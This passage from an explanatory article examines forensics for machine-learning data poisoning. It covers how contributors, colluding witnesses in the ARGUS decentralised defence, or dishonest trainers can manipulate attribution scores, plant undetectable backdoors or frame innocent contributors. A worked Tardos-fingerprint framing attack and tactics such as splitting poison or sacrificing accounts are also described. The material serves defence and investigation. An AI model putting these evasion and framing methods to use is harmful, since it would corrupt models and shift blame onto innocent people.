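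Rose and colleagues suggest adding cryptographic commitments, which other researchers have developed for this purpose. A commitment fixes the content of a message without revealing it, so the sender can't change it later. Commitments could show that the model gave a certain answer to a certain input, but not whether the client came across that input by chance or searched for one that would incriminate somebody.

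Contributors can also influence attribution scores through the data they supply. Wang and colleagues studied a developer who pays contributors according to how often their examples rank among the most influential. Dishonest contributors raised their payments to between 185% and 643% of the original amount by making changes to their own data that people would not notice. The most effective attack required only query access to an earlier version of the model.

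*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* reports a similar result for federated learning. One of ten clients manipulated its updates and rose from last place in the ranking to between second and seventh, depending on the dataset and network. The change in the model's accuracy ranged from −4.4 to +7.1 percentage points. A standard filter for unusual updates flagged the client in at most 2% of rounds, compared with the 10% expected from picking a client at random. The manipulation also changed the honest clients' scores relative to one another.

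These attackers wanted credit for improving the model, while a poisoner wants to avoid blame for one particular error. Neither paper tested whether a contributor can frame a chosen rival, but a poisoner may not need to manipulate any scores to do so. If a rival's honest photographs often contain hats, using a hat as the trigger could make the rival look responsible.

Attribution scores can also be misleading when nobody has tampered with them. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK, a fast attribution method for large networks. TRAK reliably identifies the most influential training examples, but its full ranking can differ considerably from the examples' true influence. This helps colluders who divide the poison into small shares, because their examples may all fall outside the most influential group.

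### Witnesses who lie

In decentralised learning, a form of federated learning with no central server, each participant (a node) exchanges model updates directly with a few neighbours and decides which updates to accept. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called ARGUS that uses the neighbours as witnesses.

When a node receives an update, it searches for a small pattern that makes the updated model output one particular label. If it finds one that works often enough, it has the sender's other neighbours run the same search. It rejects the update only if at least κ of them report a similar pattern. This works because neighbours that examine the same backdoor tend to find the same trigger, while the patterns found in false alarms depend on each neighbour's own data and look random.

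Nodes reject far fewer honest updates when they consult the witnesses. In tests on CIFAR-10 with two attackers among 16 nodes, nodes that relied only on their own searches rejected 43.5% of all updates when everyone had similar data. When the nodes' data differed greatly, they rejected 82%, mostly because a node with many images of one class looked as if it were planting a backdoor for that class. Asking the neighbours reduced this to 14%, about the same as rejecting only the attackers' updates.

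An attacker acting as a witness can protect an accomplice by reporting that the accomplice's update is clean, or help frame an honest node by reporting a trigger that isn't there. Catching the accomplice despite such lies requires each sender to have at least κ + 1 honest neighbours, so that one can raise the alarm and κ can confirm it. Preventing the framing requires κ to be larger than the number of attackers who might confirm a false alarm.

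Sometimes no value of κ meets both conditions. Biswas and colleagues tested a network of four honest nodes and four attackers, all neighbours of one another. Each honest node had four attackers as neighbours, so κ had to be at least five to rule out framing. But each attacker had only four honest neighbours, so honest nodes could catch attackers only if κ was at most three. With κ set to three, ARGUS detected 16.4% of the malicious updates, and the backdoor worked 26% of the time. No honest node had an update rejected, probably because the attackers sent random patterns that didn't match any false alarm.

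ARGUS can also permanently exclude a node after repeated rejections. In the CIFAR-10 tests, it wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest updates. Biswas and colleagues calculate that the probability of a node excluding a given honest neighbour within 50 rounds is at most 0.02%, assuming that every honest node has the same error rate and that errors in different rounds are independent. When they relax the independence assumption, the bound stays below 1%. However, a node with rare data could have a much higher error rate. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which the nodes' data naturally differs, ARGUS wrongly rejected between 27% and 40% of honest updates. The model remained accurate, but an investigator could not treat a rejection as evidence of guilt.

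ARGUS also assumes that triggers are small patches. Biswas and colleagues say that it does not cover triggers made of ordinary objects, such as the hats Khaddaj and colleagues describe.

### When the trainer fabricates the evidence

Whoever trains the model is in the best position to frame a contributor. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest trainer can inflate a chosen example's influence score by slightly altering the model's parameters, without changing the training data. With simple classifiers built on features from an existing network, the trainer could move up to 88% of randomly chosen images to the top of the influence ranking while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy. Allowing a larger loss raised this to 94%. Yadav and colleagues also prove that some examples have scores that no choice of model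 can change, but an innocent contributor can't be sure of having supplied one.

According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a malicious trainer can also plant a backdoor directly, in a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. The trainer can do this even if an outsider verifies that they followed the prescribed training procedure, by manipulating the random numbers that the procedure uses. If so, a backdoor doesn't prove that any contributor supplied poison.

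Dishonest distributors pose a similar problem in fingerprinting. In *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme Based on Tardos Codes* (2010), Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues found that a distributor can frame a customer without releasing that customer's copy. The distributor uses a copy that other people pirated and lies about the code's secret biases.

Suppose three colluders each supply a random third of the symbols in a pirated copy. An innocent customer's codeword will match the copy at about three-quarters of the positions. Their total score is still zero on average, because most of the matches involve common symbols, which earn few points. The distributor can now replace the true bias at some positions with a new random one. Averaged over the new biases, each match there is worth

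(1/π) · ln((1 − t)/t)

points, where t is the smallest bias the code allows. For three colluders, t is 1/900 and each match is worth about 2.16 points. Each mismatch costs the same amount. Since matches outnumber mismatches by three to one, the customer gains 2.16 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 1.08 points on average for each position the distributor changes. The average colluder scores 2m/(3π), or about 0.21m, so changing a fifth of the m positions is enough to give an innocent customer the same score. The false biases follow the correct distribution, so a judge who looks only at them can't detect the fraud.

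Asymmetric fingerprinting prevents the distributor from learning the complete codewords. In Pfitzmann's original version, customers choose their own codewords and commit to them. This doesn't work with Tardos codes, because each codeword has to follow the secret biases. Charpentier and colleagues solve the problem with a kind of sealed lottery:

1. For each position, the distributor prepares N encrypted symbols, of which a share p are 1s and the rest are 0s.
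2. The distributor publishes them in a directory that nobody can alter afterwards.
3. The customer picks one symbol without being able to read the others, and the distributor can't see which one the customer picked.
4. The distributor learns the customer's symbols at some positions, which is enough to draw up a list of suspects for a judge. The customer doesn't know which positions these are.

The customer gets a 1 with probability p, as the code requires, and the distributor can't change the biases after a copy leaks.

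In coded training, a dishonest model owner could frame Ann by adding poison to exactly those models that include her data. The pattern of backdoored models would then match her codeword perfectly. Publishing a commitment to the inclusion matrix before training would stop the owner from changing the matrix later, but wouldn't stop this attack, because the owner already knows Ann's codeword. An outside auditor could detect the attack by retraining one of the backdoored models on the data that contributors actually submitted. If the backdoor didn't reappear, the owner would have to explain where it came from. The auditor would need the data, a record of how the owner trained the model, and random numbers that the owner could not have chosen.

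### One person with many accounts

Opening more accounts usually adds much less work for an attacker than for the investigator. An attacker who opens 20 accounts instead of two does ten times as much work, but the investigator's Tardos code has to be 100 times as long. With 1,000 users and a 1% chance of any false accusation, the code for 20 accounts needs about 22,700 positions.

A person can also use extra accounts to confirm a false accusation. The rule in ARGUS counts nodes, so someone who controls several of an honest node's neighbours can supply several confirmations, but would still have to guess what pattern the accuser had found.

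An attacker can also sacrifice some accounts. Fingerprinting codes are guaranteed only to identify at least one colluder, so a coalition could have one account supply the most obvious poison while the others stay well hidden. The remaining accounts may still supply enough poison for the backdoor to work, so the owner should retrain the model without the accused contributor's data and test the trigger again before ending the investigation.

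### Identity checks and signed records

Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get. If each account must belong to a different verified person, an attacker who wants 20 accounts has to recruit, bribe or hack 20 people. Developers can then more reasonably plan for small coalitions, and someone who has been accused will find it harder to return under a new name. But developers can't check the identity of everyone who writes on the open web, and identity checks don't stop an attacker who steals an account whose owner has already been verified.

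A signed record can settle a dispute over what a contributor submitted. Before sending each example, the contributor computes a hash, a short string that would change if anyone altered the example, and signs it with a private digital key. An independent registry stores the signed hash with the date. If the owner later claims that Ann sent a poisoned image, the owner has to produce an image that matches one of her signed hashes, and Ann can't deny having signed that hash. Adding a random string to each example before computing the hash stops outsiders from using the registry to test guesses about private data.

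The registry shows only that someone used Ann's key to sign that image. It doesn't show whether an intruder had stolen the key, whether Ann had copied the image from a website without knowing about the trigger, or whether the model's owner trained on the image. Her signature on a photograph of a cat in a hat would be valid whether she took the photograph for fun or to plant a backdoor.
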